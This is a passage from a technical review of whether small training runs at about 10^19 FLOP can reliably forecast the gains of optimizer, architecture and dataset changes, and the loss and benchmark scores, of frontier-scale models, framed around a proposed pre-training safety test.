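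If the most important gains grow with compute, ordinary progress also looks slower in small models than at the frontier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses rates of progress from Gundlach and colleagues of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Two years of normal progress would then appear as a 2.3-fold gain in small runs and a 6.3-fold gain in frontier runs. A developer who judges a small run against the frontier rate will therefore overlook some improvements that are well ahead of the trend for small models.

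### Optimizer gains and the problem of tuning

Research on optimizers has raised the opposite worry, that a gain in a small run will disappear at larger scale. For years the standard optimizer was AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon treat the parameters of each layer as a matrix and use its structure to choose a better adjustment. Their inventors have often claimed that these optimizers halve the compute or time needed for training.

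Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten of these alternatives with AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned all of each optimizer's main settings, one at a time, until no change brought a significant improvement. They measured an optimizer's gain by how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

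The best optimizers had a gain of about 1.4 at the smallest size, but only 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. Curves fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, which takes only 6 × 10^21 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. A small run at 10^19 FLOP would have shown a gain of roughly 1.3 for Muon, even though this forecast implies no gain at frontier scale.

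Many of the larger published gains over AdamW came from comparing new optimizers with a poorly tuned AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely used set of settings from GPT-3 doubled the training speed of a 100-million-parameter model, as large a gain as many new optimizers had claimed. A developer who compares a well-tuned new recipe with a poorly tuned old one can get a false alarm in the same way.

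The ranking also changed with the amount of training text. Muon did best at up to four times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but two other optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro at more than 30 times the usual ratio. In other comparisons, the order of two optimizers changed as the learning rate decayed, which is another reason to compare finished runs.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the shrinking gains result from poor tuning. A full search for the best settings takes too much compute on a large model, so researchers carry settings over from smaller ones, and the right way to do this differs between optimizers. They derived rules for how the learning rate should change with the network's width and depth, and made weight decay inversely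 proportional to width. With these rules, the optimizers Muon, Soap and Shampoo kept a gain of about 1.4 as models grew from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the gain quickly disappeared with incorrect rules.

This explanation is plausible, but it does not fully account for the results of Wen and colleagues, who also predicted suitable settings for their largest models. They checked the predictions against a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW, so Muon could have been at a disadvantage there. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can amount to a 40% change in compute, which is as large as the entire gain.

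*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found almost the same exponent, about 0.05, for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. The gain was 1.55 for Muon and 2.01 for the modified version. The similar exponents support the idea that these gains stay constant as scale increases, although the fits assume a floor of zero because the data were insufficient to determine a better value.

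In one small experiment, tuning changed whether an algorithm's advantage shrank or grew with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared two versions of weight decay for Muon in models with 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. When both used the same settings, the new version's advantage shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte as the models grew. When each used its own best settings, the advantage was much smaller but increased with model size, from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte.

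Reusing old training settings can just as easily hide a gain that grows with scale. A transformer with rescaling between its layers had a better scaling exponent than the standard transformer, but this advantage disappeared when Chen and colleagues trained it with the standard transformer's settings. A developer who reused those settings to save money would have concluded that the change did not become more useful with scale.

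The table compares these gains at Hillebrandt's budget and at 10^25 FLOP. Both amounts are the compute used by the old recipe, and most of the figures for 10^25 FLOP are extrapolated from far smaller runs.

| Change | Gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain at 10^25 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW to Muon | 1.3 | below 1 | Wen and colleagues |
| AdamW to Muon | 1.4 | 1.4, if it stays constant | Qiu and colleagues |
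| Standard transformer to Untied-Grow | 1.4 | 2.7 | Chen and colleagues |
| 2020 to 2022 scaling laws | 1.0 | about 46 | formula in Gundlach and colleagues |
| LSTM to transformer | about 50 | about 2,000 | fits in Gundlach and colleagues |

The first four changes are almost indistinguishable at 10^19 FLOP, but their predicted gains at 10^25 range from less than 1 to about 46.

### How much tuning small models need

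If poor tuning causes much of this confusion, better experiments could make small runs more trustworthy. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for this. Other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues found scaling laws in models with as few as 4 million, which train in under an hour on one GPU, but only after a very thorough search for good settings.

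Researchers trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters under many randomly chosen combinations of settings, then checked the resulting scaling laws on larger models with up to 268 million parameters. When they used the best of 4 combinations at each size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. A rough law appeared with 64, and an accurate one with 256.

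Other choices mattered less. How the parameters were counted made little difference. Choosing the best settings separately for each combination of model size and amount of text halved the squared error of the predictions. Letting the learning rate decay reduced the squared error by 98%, but a recognisable law existed even without the decay.

The reason small models need so much tuning is that few combinations of settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible result. At 134 million, 28.1% did. Lourie and colleagues describe this with an effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the settings still matter near the best combination. If the developer tries M random combinations, the expected distance from the best loss shrinks as

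$$\varepsilon \sim M^{-2/\gamma}$$

Running four times as many trials halves the error when γ is 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth when γ is 1. In the experiments, γ fell towards 1 as the models grew, so a large model needs far fewer trials than a small one.

That is encouraging for Hillebrandt's 290-million-parameter run, which is slightly larger than their biggest model. The developer still needs to tune, because an error of 0.1 bits per character is large for this purpose. It is about 10% of a small model's loss on English text, whereas a fourfold gain lowered the loss by only 6% in the invented example two sections ago.

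A thorough search is cheap by the standards of AI companies. At 20 tokens per parameter, 256 runs at each of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters take about 5 × 10^19 FLOP in total, five times Hillebrandt's budget. At the GPU prices given earlier, they would cost around $100 or less. The same search with 290-million-parameter models would cost about $3,000 to $5,000 for each recipe. Even then, the developer would know the gain very well at only one size and would still have to extrapolate to larger models.

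### Where normalization goes

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on where to place a transformer's normalization layers, a question that took the field almost three years to settle. These layers keep the numbers passing through the network within a suitable range. The original 2017 design applied them after adding each block's output to the signal (*post-norm*). Later designs applied them to each block's input instead (*pre-norm*), which made training more stable, especially in deep networks. Early comparisons disagreed about which was better, but a theoretical analysis in 2020 largely decided the matter in favour of pre-norm.

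For the new comparison, they trained models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using between 128 and 512 random combinations of settings for each size and design. They fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. The whole comparison took about as much compute as training a handful of billion-parameter models.

Post-norm was harder to tune at every size and became only slightly easier as the models grew. Models with equal loss did equally well on several simple benchmarks regardless of design, so comparing the designs by loss was reasonable. Pre-norm improved faster within the sizes tested.

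The forecast for much larger models depended on an assumption. When each design had its own floor E, the fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually win. When both shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. The reason follows from the form of the law, since with separate floors

$$L_{\text{old}}(C) - L_{\text{new}}(C) = (E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{new}}) + A\,C^{-a} - B\,C^{-b}$$

and the last two terms disappear as C grows. The design with the lower floor wins in the end, whatever the exponents are. The compute-equivalent gain can even become infinite, because once the new recipe's loss is below the old recipe's floor, the old recipe cannot match it with any amount of compute.

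There is a good argument that different models share the same loss floor. In theory, the floor depends on how unpredictable the text is, not on the model, and Gundlach and colleagues found values close to 1.9 for the LSTM and both of their transformers. But a fitted floor can also absorb errors in the rest of the formula, and small runs measure it poorly because their loss is still far above it.

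Lourie and colleagues fitted the same scaling law to several independent samples, each with 128 training runs at each of four model sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the measured sizes but spread apart at larger ones, because their estimates of the lowest reachable loss varied widely. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against simply choosing the model with the lowest extrapolated loss. They give more weight to how the designs compare near the measured sizes, how hard each design is to tune, and whether tuning gets easier with scale.

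That advice works well for choosing between two designs, but a safety test requires predicting the size of the gain at a much larger scale. The successful predictions went from 34 million parameters to 268 million, which is about 60 times more compute, while going from 10^19 to 10^25 FLOP takes a million times more. A developer can narrow that gap by adding runs at 10^21 FLOP, which would cost roughly $1,300 to $2,100 each at the same GPU prices, and at 10^22 FLOP, which would cost roughly $13,000 to $21,000 each. For these larger runs, the developer could rely mainly on settings predicted from the smaller ones and check them with a few trials.

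The method also applies only to changes in the model or its training algorithm. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier findings that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their pretraining loss is equal, even if their architectures differ. If the new recipe includes a new dataset, equal loss no longer implies equal ability, so even a perfectly tuned scaling law for loss may not show which model will be more capable.

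## Whether a gain from better data holds at larger scale

A new dataset changes which kinds of text a model predicts well, so loss is a less reliable guide to ability than when only the algorithm changes. The developer has to compare the recipes on text from outside both datasets or on benchmark questions, and which recipe scores better can depend on the test chosen.

### How the training data changes the meaning of loss

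Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, measured the loss of more than 6,000 checkpoints on ordinary text and on nine benchmarks. On a benchmark, they counted only the loss on the correct answer, given the question. For any one training corpus, the two losses follow a curve:

$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

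Each E is the lowest loss that models trained on that corpus can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants.

They then changed one part of the recipe at a time. Model size, passage length and optimizer settings had almost no effect on the curve. Changing the tokenizer or replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, shifted it slightly, while changing the corpus shifted it a lot.

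The table shows four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on 8 billion tokens. Each took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train, twice Hillebrandt's budget. C4 is filtered web text. The Pile combines 22 sources, including research papers, code and legal opinions, and is used here without its copyrighted parts.

| Model and training corpus | Average loss on text from five corpora | Loss on MMLU | Loss on HellaSwag | Average loss on five benchmarks |
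|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |
| Llama, the Pile | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.68 |
| Mamba, the Pile | 3.41 | 4.51 | 3.23 | 4.70 |

The two models trained on the Pile are almost identical, despite their different architectures. The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on text, but the FineWeb-Edu model is far better on MMLU, while the C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations. The Llama model trained on the Pile has the lowest loss of the three but does worse on the benchmarks than the FineWeb-Edu model.

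Testing on held-out text from the new dataset would be especially misleading. On text from each of C4, the Pile and FineWeb-Edu, the model trained on that corpus did best. A developer who trained and tested on the new dataset could therefore see a large gain even if the dataset was mediocre.

Even when models train on the same data, equal loss means only roughly equal ability. Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu had the same loss on held-out FineWeb-Edu text, but their average benchmark losses differed by 0.16. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite research in which making a model deeper during training changed the relation between loss and accuracy. Untied-Grow, from the previous section, also deepens the model during training, so its improvement in loss may not mean an equal improvement in ability.

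### Data and model improvements from 2019 to 2025

A 2026 experiment compared the gains from data with those from model design at up to 10^19 FLOP. The researchers took an open model recipe and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models from scratch using combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, whose creators filtered a much larger collection with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model.

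The researchers evaluated the models on OLMES, a suite of ten relatively easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because loss would not have been comparable across corpora. They trained at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and looked for the best model size at each. All models used the same tokenizer and a context length of 2,048 tokens. The researchers tuned the peak learning rate at a few sizes and used a fitted formula for the rest, except for OLMo 2, which came with recommended settings for small models.

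At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data improved efficiency 12.0-fold, or 1.51-fold a year. Better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold over six years, or 1.24-fold a year. Together they improved it 1.57-fold a year.

The two kinds of improvement seemed largely independent. The researchers trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and predicted each score by adding one number for the recipe and one for the corpus. This explained 88% of the variance in the scores, and the rest includes noise as well as any interaction. However, fully independent gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to about 44-fold, whereas the total gain over six years was only about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year). Multiplying separate gains also overstated the total for the algorithmic changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

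Oddly, the NeoX recipe beat GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets but lost to it at 10^19 FLOP. The researchers suspect benchmark noise, because NeoX had the lower loss on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu. They trained at least three models with different random seeds for each point on the scaling curves, but only one for each of the 49 combinations. They expect the true uncertainty about the model recipes to be larger than their error bars, because they tuned few settings.

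The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile was designed for variety, and its patents and parliamentary proceedings probably help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The researchers expect it to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it contains more text. A small run can therefore underrate a corpus whose main strength is its size or breadth.

They also give reasons why careful selection may matter less for large models. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs for better text, while a large model has capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a run as long as a frontier model's would have to repeat dozens of times. On the other hand, much of the research on model design has made larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and a comparison at 10^19 FLOP doesn't measure that benefit.

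The combined rate of 1.57-fold a year is well below the 2.8-fold from Ho and colleagues. To explain the gap, the researchers point to the small scale of their runs, their choice of benchmarks, recipes and corpora, and their omission of improvements in tokenizers and the handling of long passages. They also did not test synthetic data, which AI models write, or newly collected data from human experts. Hillebrandt worried about private data, and a company's advantage could well come from such sources. If the 12-fold gain held at full scale, a company that moved from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one in a single step would gain about 11 months by the earlier formula for jumps.

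### Choosing between 25 corpora with small models

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether small models can identify the better of two corpora. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora, with three random seeds and 100 tokens per parameter. Some corpora were well-known collections, and others were variants made by changing the filters, removing sources or mixing two collections.

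The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. For each pair, the prediction was correct if the corpus that gave the higher OLMES score with the small model also gave the higher score with the largest one. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters were correct about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

By the exact sizes that Magnusson and colleagues list, the small models had 151.9 million parameters and 15.0 billion tokens, and the largest had 1.18 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The compute was

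$$6 \times 1.519 \times 10^{8} \times 1.5 \times 10^{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19}$$

The experiment used about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP for a small model and 7.1 × 10^20 for a large one, about 52 times as much. The small model's compute almost exactly matches Hillebrandt's budget. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 700,000 times as much compute as the small model, so the experiment covers less than a third of the distance to V4 Pro on a logarithmic scale.

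An accuracy of 80% means about 60 wrong choices among the 300 pairs. Some of those pairs may have been nearly tied, since changing the seed could shift a large model's accuracy by up to two percentage points. Magnusson and colleagues also saw the scaling curves of different corpora cross frequently, although they found it hard to separate real crossings from noise. Fitting scaling laws to several sizes could in principle predict a crossing, but none of the eight methods they tried led to better choices than ranking models of one size with the same compute.

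Intermediate checkpoints ranked corpora as well as finished models trained with equal compute. This is consistent with the earlier warning about unfinished models, because every corpus here had the same training schedule and so the same disadvantage. A developer who only wants to rank corpora can therefore compare runs before they finish.

The 80% figure may be too pessimistic for a safety test in one respect, because a dataset that caused a jump should stand out more clearly than the average corpus in this collection. But even a correct ranking does not show how large the gain is.

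### Benchmarks that work for small models

The reliability of the ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used the same models to investigate why in *Signal and Noise*. They define signal as the difference between the best and worst models' scores divided by the models' average score, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints divided by the average of those scores. Neither measure alone predicted how often the small models' ranking would identify the better corpus, but the ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks.

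They also tried replacing the usual score, such as the share of correct answers, with the bits per byte of the correct answer. The table shows how often models with 150 million parameters ranked two corpora in the same order as models with 1 billion.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | everyday situations | 74.3% | 95.3% |
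| PIQA | physical common sense | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HumanEval | programming | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MBPP | programming | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | harder mathematics | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| Average score over 30 benchmarks | | 77.0% | 83.7% |

With the usual score, the two mathematics benchmarks were no better than guessing, because models this small solve almost no problems. Bits per byte can still show that one model gives the right answer a higher probability than another, even if neither would write that answer.

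The improvement in mathematics may not extend to predicting accuracy. Heineman and colleagues measure both the small and the large models in bits per byte, so the 90% refers to predicting which large model will have the lower bits per byte. When Magnusson and colleagues used the small models' probabilities to predict the large models' accuracy on the same two benchmarks, they hardly beat chance. For programming, the small models' probabilities did predict the large models' accuracy in about 80% of cases.

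Removing poor questions can help more than adding new ones. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios ranked corpora more reliably than all 57 did. Ten of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Averaging the last few checkpoints also made predictions more accurate. When models with 60 million parameters were used to predict results at 1 billion, it raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points for the 30-benchmark average.

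### How the learning rate can change the winner

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, criticise *DataDecide* for using the same training settings with every corpus, because a company would tune the settings of its large run to the data it had chosen. The best corpus is therefore the one that does best after tuning. In their test with a 125-million-parameter model, the web corpus DCLM-Baseline did better on loss and benchmarks than a version with stricter removal of repeated text, but the stricter version did better after a slight increase in the learning rate.

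They explain this with a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the loss on the validation text changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

where g is the gradient on the training text, which determines the direction of the step, g_val is the gradient on the validation text, and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how well the training text matches the validation text. The second grows with the square of the learning rate, so it can reverse the ranking at ordinary rates but hardly matters at very low ones.

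Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They compared 23 corpora, tuning the large models (up to 1 billion parameters) separately for each. At ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between the small and large models' results on the corpora was below 0.75. At very low rates, it was above 0.92 for all three small models they tried.

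This method can rank datasets using little compute, but it cannot measure a jump. A model trained this slowly stays far from its best performance, so its results do not show how much compute the new data would save. To measure that, the developer still has to tune both recipes, which takes little compute at 10^19 FLOP by the estimates in the previous section.

### Mixtures and filters

When data is plentiful, the best proportions of each source seem to change little with model size. *Domain2Vec* (2025) mixed C4 with a second corpus in different proportions and trained models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. On each validation set, the mixtures ranked almost the same at both sizes, but the ranking varied greatly between validation sets. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) used results from small models to predict how mixtures would rank for models with up to 1 billion parameters.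 A simple formula that adds up the effects of the sources predicted most of the order correctly, but this result is less certain at the largest size, where only 64 mixtures were compared.

It is less clear whether the best filter changes with scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that keeps the documents most similar to benchmark questions. Across more than 500 models trained with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, the method had a gain of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 over unfiltered data. This is good evidence that a gain from data can persist over a thousandfold increase in compute, starting at Hillebrandt's budget. The method also beat DCLM-Baseline when the benchmarks used to select documents were different from those used to test the models, so the gain does not come only from matching the test.

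The same experiments suggest that larger models need less strict filtering. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend in a similar experiment after accounting for noise, and suggests that the first result depends on extrapolation. Older evidence for a trend comes from CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), keeping only the best 10 to 20% of the data worked best at the smallest compute budget, but less strict filters worked better as the budget grew up to 20-fold. This happened because a strict filter leaves so little data that a long run must repeat it many times.

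### When good data runs out

Repetition is the best-understood reason why a small run can lead developers to choose the wrong data. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed WikiText, 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles, with ordinary web text. They trained a model with 1.17 billion parameters on 3.74 billion tokens and looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on held-out Wikipedia articles. The best mixture was 85% web text, and the model saw WikiText about five times. In a test with a sixteenth of the tokens, the best mixture contained no web text, because a model trained only on WikiText would see it just twice.

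The remedy is to shrink the good dataset along with the run. If a run of T tokens takes a share h from a dataset of n tokens, it goes through the dataset Th/n times. Dividing both T and n by S leaves this number unchanged:

$$\frac{(T/S)\,h}{n/S} = \frac{T\,h}{n}$$

With this correction, the short test predicted the best mixture to within 10 percentage points instead of missing it by 85. The correction worked for all models with at least 124 million parameters but made the prediction worse for one with 30 million. That smallest model did best with about 24 passes through WikiText, and the reduced dataset contained too little distinct text for it to learn from.

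Zhou and colleagues kept the model's size fixed and varied only the length of training. Wang and Kanamori (2026) show in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* that size also has an effect. They took 80% of the training text from a small specialised dataset and let the number of passes over it determine the length of the run. On scientific and mathematical text, 16 passes were better than 8 for a model with 50 million parameters, but 8 were better at 80 million. At 520 million, the loss was about 0.5 lower with 8 passes than with 16, although the run was half as long. The longer run used about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, so this reversal happened well below Hillebrandt's budget.

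A simple identity explains why repeating the small run would not have revealed the reversal. Let m be the small model's advantage from more passes (b) over fewer (a), and let δ be the change in loss from the small model to the large one for each choice. Then

$$L_{\text{large}}(b) - L_{\text{large}}(a) = \delta(b) - \delta(a) - m$$

and the ranking reverses when the difference between the two changes is larger than m. A hundred small runs would measure m very precisely, but they give no information about δ. That takes models of several sizes. Wang and Kanamori used the trend across models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters to choose three candidates for larger models. On medical and legal text, the candidates included the best of the seven options originally tested, at both 200 and 520 million parameters. Simply taking the best three from the 80-million-parameter model gave a worse result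 at 520 million.

The difference in repetition is much greater at frontier scale. Suppose a company has 100 billion tokens of excellent private data and wants it to make up 10% of a 33-trillion-token run, as long as V4 Pro's. The large model would train on this data 33 times. A small run of 5.8 billion tokens with the same mix would use less than 1% of the data and repeat none of it, so it could show a gain that shrinks or disappears at full size. To match the repetition, the developer would have to cut the private dataset to about 18 million tokens, a reduction by a factor of 5,700. The experiments with WikiText reduced the dataset by a factor of at most 16.

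Even with matching, the two models would differ in size. In both sets of experiments, larger models did best with fewer passes, so the 33 passes would probably work better for a small model than for the frontier model, and the test would overstate the value of the data. The developer could check for this by running the matched test at several model sizes and seeing whether the gain shrinks as the models get larger.

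## From a small run to the final model's loss and abilities

To forecast what the full-size model will be able to do under a fixed recipe, the developer has to predict its loss from small runs and then predict its abilities from that loss. Researchers can predict loss accurately over moderate increases in scale. Predicting abilities from loss is much harder, especially for abilities that small models lack entirely.

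### Marin's forecasts of loss

The best public evidence on loss comes from Delphi, the family of models that Marin trained with a single recipe. Marin fitted a scaling law to Delphi's 81 small runs, at seven compute budgets of up to 3.64 × 10^20 FLOP according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). It then *pre-registered* (committed to in advance) a forecast of the final loss for a run of 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times the compute of the largest small run. The large run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 628 billion tokens. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss.

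An error of 0.2% is small even though most of a large model's loss is the floor, which more compute cannot reduce. If the floor were 85% of the loss, the error would be 1.3% of the rest. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, that is equivalent to an error of about 14% in compute, so a forecast this accurate could reveal a gain as small as 1.4.

This accuracy took a lot of preparation. Delphi's recipe includes rules for changing the settings as the models grow. One of them lowers the learning rate for longer runs in proportion to

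$$\left(\frac{2.5 \text{ billion}}{D}\right)^{0.3}$$

where D is the number of training tokens. For the largest model, this correction alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth. Marin also ran a sweep of 3,737 training runs with different optimizer settings, according to *Meta Models*. And the factor of 300 describes only the distance from the largest small runs. If the 81 runs were spread evenly over the seven budgets, those at the top budget alone used about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 4% of the compute for the large run.

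Marin also forecast the loss of a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. The team preregistered a loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*), and the summary published with Liang's post reports that the run beat this forecast. A lower loss than forecast is good for the developer, but it is also the kind of error that a safety test most needs to avoid.

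A larger Marin run has been harder to predict. It has about 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and Marin's official scaling law for it is based on only four smaller runs. *Meta Models* checked the law against 14 checkpoints from the first 15% of training and found an average error of 0.058, or 2% to 3% if the loss was between 2 and 3. The model was unfinished, so this error is not directly comparable with Delphi's 0.2%.

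In the same experiment, data from the start of the large run made the predictions more accurate. TabPFN, a general-purpose model for making predictions from tables of data, had an average error of 0.079 on those checkpoints when given only the four smaller runs. Adding the first 3.84% of the large run cut the error to 0.022. *Meta Models* cautions that the experiment doesn't establish whether the smaller runs still contributed anything once TabPFN had the early data from the large run.

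*Predict before you train* (2026), a particle physics study, fitted a scaling law to models trained with even less compute, at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP. It used the law to predict the loss of five later models, the largest of which used more than 100 times as much compute. The worst error was 0.66% and the average was 0.26%. However, the measured loss fell by only 3% from the smallest of the five models to the largest, so the worst error was about a fifth of the improvement that a developer would want to predict.

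### Why one small run cannot predict the large one

All these forecasts used several runs at different budgets. Hillebrandt proposed a single pause at a single budget, which gives one point on the loss curve and no information about its slope. In the formula from the section on algorithms, L = E + AC^(−α), the floor E, the constant A and the exponent α are all unknown. A single run with compute C₀ and loss L₀ gives one equation. Whatever values the developer assumes for E and α, some value of A makes the curve pass through the point exactly. The forecast then becomes

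$$L(C) = E + (L_0 - E)\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

In this invented example, the small run has a loss of 3.0 at 10^19 FLOP and the floor is 1.8. The last column is for a run the size of Grok 4.

| Assumed exponent α | Loss at 10^19 FLOP | Loss at 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Loss at 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 2.29 |
| 0.10 | 3.00 | 2.48 | 2.00 |
| 0.15 | 3.00 | 2.31 | 1.88 |

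All three curves fit the small run equally well. But with an exponent of 0.15, the recipe would reach about the same loss at 3 × 10^21 FLOP as it would at 5 × 10^26 FLOP with an exponent of 0.05. A developer could use the exponent from an old recipe, but this assumes that the new recipe doesn't change the exponent, which the test is partly meant to check.

More runs narrow the range of possible slopes without removing the uncertainty. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that an error in the exponent matters more the further the forecast extends, in proportion to the logarithm of the distance. Uncertainty about the floor comes on top. If the estimated exponent is off by δ, the forecast is wrong by a factor in compute of roughly

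$$\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{\delta/\alpha}$$

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.005, this is a factor of 1.3 over Delphi's 300-fold distance. It is a factor of 2.4 over the 50-million-fold distance from 10^19 FLOP to Grok 4's estimated compute. The formula also assumes that the curve keeps its shape, which nobody has tested over a distance as large as the second.

The accuracy of the predictions also depends on the range of compute the small runs cover. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, the analysis of Delphi's later training stage, lets readers remove the largest of the small models from a fit and see how the predictions for 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP change. The predictions get worse when the fit stops at 2 × 10^20 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^20, and with an even lower limit the fit fails.

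If a 300-fold extrapolation is about the largest that has publicly worked, a fit to runs of up to 10^19 FLOP can forecast a run of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 1/200 of Chinchilla's training compute. To forecast a run the size of Grok 4, the developer would need small runs of up to about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At the chip speed and prices used earlier, one such run costs between $2 million and $3.5 million. A company can afford that, since it is less than 1% of Grok 4's estimated cost, but the resulting model is far too large to be assumed harmless.

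Delphi's forecast also applies only to models trained with close to the best balance of parameters and text. The largest was trained on about 25 tokens per parameter, and Marin notes that its recipe is not designed for the much higher ratios that companies often choose.

### From loss to test scores

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave the developer with a number that has no direct meaning for safety. A loss of 2.0 does not tell anyone whether a model can find a security flaw. Researchers therefore try to convert loss into benchmark scores, and the obstacle is that small models get almost everything wrong. Below about 10^21 FLOP, the Delphi models' accuracy stays near chance, although the probabilities they give to right answers improve smoothly.

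Marin gets around this with a *two-stage forecast*. The first stage predicts a score that changes gradually, often called a proxy metric. For questions with written answers, it is the bits per byte of a correct solution, as in the comparisons of datasets. For multiple-choice questions, it is based on the probability of each option. The second stage converts the proxy into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. For written answers, the two stages are

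$$\text{BPB}(C) = B_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 \text{BPB}(C))}}$$

where BPB stands for bits per byte, B∞ is its floor and b₁ is negative, since accuracy rises as the bits per byte fall. Marin fits the second curve to other organisations' models, because its own small models are all near chance and cannot show where accuracy starts to rise. It has used this method to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

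Small errors in the first stage can become large ones in the second. Suppose accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as the bits per byte fall from 0.60 to 0.40. At 0.50 bits per byte, a forecast error of 0.01, or 2%, changes the predicted accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points. At 0.80, the same error makes almost no difference because accuracy is close to zero. The accuracy forecast is therefore least reliable while an ability is emerging, which is when safety testers most need it.

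van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested the two-stage method on Delphi and GSM8K. The 10^23 FLOP model solves 25.9% of the problems. When they fitted both stages to Delphi's smaller models, the method predicted a score of practically zero and was wrong by 16 to 24 points. When they fitted the second stage to eleven stronger models from other developers, the S-curve was good, but small errors in the predicted bits per byte still led to poor forecasts of accuracy.

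They also point out that a developer at the frontier has no stronger models to use for the second stage. Even when such models exist, they were trained on different text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the training corpus strongly affects how loss on ordinary text relates to loss on a benchmark. A developer testing a new dataset would therefore be converting the proxy to accuracy using a relation derived from other datasets.

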